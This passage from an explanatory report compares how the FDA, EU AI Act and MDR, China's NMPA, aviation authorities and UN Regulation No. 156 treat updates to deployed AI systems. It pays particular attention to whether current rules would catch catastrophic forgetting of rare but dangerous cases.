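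The FDA's guidance covers devices that update automatically, and the agency will consider plans for them, but it notes their added complexity and suggests limiting how far automatic updates can go. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* states that a plan is not "blanket permission for autonomous learning". *AEGIS* describes marketed devices as generally locked after authorisation, which leaves room for exceptions, but it remains unclear whether the FDA has authorised any device that changes its own weights in service.

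Few manufacturers use even the slower route. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, examined AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. They found plans for 43 of 794 devices, or 5.4%, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The researchers call this a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers are still unidentified. Only 72% of the plans had public information on all four elements they looked for, so for about 12 of the 43 devices a hospital couldn't get a complete outline of the plan from public documents.

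Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a scarring lung disease, shows that the route can work. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under its plan. The new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original, on patients whose data had not been used in training. The protocol also called for checking that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the previous one in subgroups of patients. These subgroup checks are the most relevant to rare cases, but in a small subgroup they would reveal only a large drop in performance.

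### European Union

The EU's AI Act allows high-risk systems to keep learning after release, within limits. Under Article 43(4), the provider (the company responsible for the system) must put it through a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Changes made by a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. Recital 128, which explains the rule, also requires that the first assessment covered those changes.

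Article 3 of the AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. It isn't always obvious whether a change meets this definition. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) uses a medical device combined with other AI systems as one of its test cases.

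If the vendor's original assessment covered retraining for new scanners, the vendor could release the hospital's update without a new assessment. If the hospital retrains the software itself and the change is substantial, Article 25 makes the hospital the provider, with a provider's legal duties. This makes clear who is responsible for the new version, and it gives hospitals a strong reason not to retrain the software themselves.

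Article 15 requires accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life. For systems that continue to learn, it also requires providers to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Such a loop would form if the hospital labelled every scan without an alarm as harmless and trained the software on those labels. Each missed danger would then make the software more likely to miss the next one. Forgetting can happen without such a loop, even when every label is correct. The general accuracy requirement could still cover forgetting, but Article 15 doesn't require a separate accuracy figure for each critical case.

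These duties don't apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

A medical device must also comply with the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR). *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* finds that the regulation has no explicit provision for approving or monitoring algorithms that learn after release, and notes that any significant change to an algorithm requires a new assessment. It suggests that this gap may lead manufacturers to freeze their models. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) stresses that manufacturers must satisfy both the AI Act and the MDR, so an update that the AI Act would allow may still be held up under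 the MDR.

### China and Japan

China has the clearest prohibition. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* explains that its medical regulator, the NMPA, does not allow a device to learn while in use. The manufacturer must lock the algorithm so that identical inputs give identical results. *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence* reports that Japan's regulator also tends to approve locked versions, and argues that locking provides certainty but loses some of the technology's advantages.

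Chinese manufacturers may still retrain a device between versions. A change to the training data alone requires a new submission if the device's performance shows a statistically significant difference from the last registered version. If it doesn't, the change is minor, and manufacturers handle it through their own quality system.

That rule could let through an update that does serious harm on rare cases. Suppose a test includes ten dangerous scans, and after an update the alarm misses five that it used to catch and catches none that it used to miss. If losses and gains were equally likely, the chance of all five changes going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)^5, or 6.25%. That is above the usual 5% threshold for significance, so the update could count as minor. Overall accuracy would hardly change either. A regulator concerned about rare cases should instead ask the manufacturer to show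 that any loss on them is small.

### Aircraft and cars

Aviation authorities distinguish between systems that finish learning before approval and systems that learn in operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls them "learned" and "learning" AI in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) and treats them as needing different kinds of assurance. In the same year, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance that covers models trained before approval but excludes learning in operation.

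SAE and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have been working on a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft, called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. It was still a draft when the FAA published its roadmap, and the two organizations planned to start with models that have finished learning.

Carmakers already update software remotely, and UN Regulation No. 156 sets rules for this in the countries that apply it. A manufacturer must have a certified process for managing updates, record which software each type of vehicle runs, and assess whether an update affects anything the authorities approved. If a remote update fails or is interrupted, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. This last requirement concerns failed installation, so it wouldn't apply to a planner that installs correctly but then drives worse.

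The regulation has no special rules for machine learning. It defines an update as a package that brings software to a new version, which describes a model trained centrally and sent to a fleet much better than it describes a car that adjusts its own weights while driving. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles, adds guidance on developing AI systems and monitoring them in operation, but carmakers have to follow it only if a regulator or contract requires it.

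The AI Act doesn't fill the gap directly. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that only a few of the Act's articles, not including Articles 15 and 43, apply to products listed in Section B of Annex I, such as cars and aircraft.

### What the rules require for rare cases

The main rules differ more on learning in service than on tested updates:

| Rules | Learning in service | Tested updates |
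|---|---|---|
| FDA | Possible within an authorised plan | No new submission if the plan covers them |
| EU AI Act | Permitted if assessed in advance | New assessment only for substantial modifications |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | No explicit provision | New assessment for significant changes |
| China's NMPA | Forbidden | New submission for major changes |
| EASA and FAA | No established route in the 2024 documents | Separate approval of design changes |
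| UN Regulation No. 156 | Not addressed | Allowed under a certified process |

The FDA's 2024 guidance, the AI Act and UN Regulation No. 156 do not mention catastrophic forgetting. Norway's health directorate, Helsedirektoratet, discusses it on an information page titled *Catastrophic Forgetting*. The page lists causes such as retraining all the weights and no longer having the old data, and suggests remedies including replay and freezing selected weights. The advice does not set a test that an update must pass.

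The FDA comes closest to requiring tests on rare cases. Its 2024 guidance tells manufacturers to check that an update preserves any performance it wasn't meant to affect. An appendix lists questions for them to consider, including which "challenging cases" and high-risk groups they will test, how they will choose the sample size, how they will avoid being misled by a reused test set, and whether they can return to the previous version. A manufacturer that worked through these questions carefully would probably find a large drop in performance on any case it had thought to list. But the FDA doesn't expect every question to apply to every device, and it sets no minimum number of rare cases to test.

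One of its examples shows how much depends on the manufacturer's choices. Software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and the manufacturer wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. The plan requires overall sensitivity to stay within a fixed margin of the original device's. Suppose the margin is two percentage points and one form of instability accounts for 1% of cases. The updated alarm could miss every patient with that form and still be within the margin, because missing them would lower overall sensitivity by at most one point.

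The manufacturer can close this gap by writing a separate limit for each critical case into its plan. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can't quietly drop those limits when an update fails to meet them.
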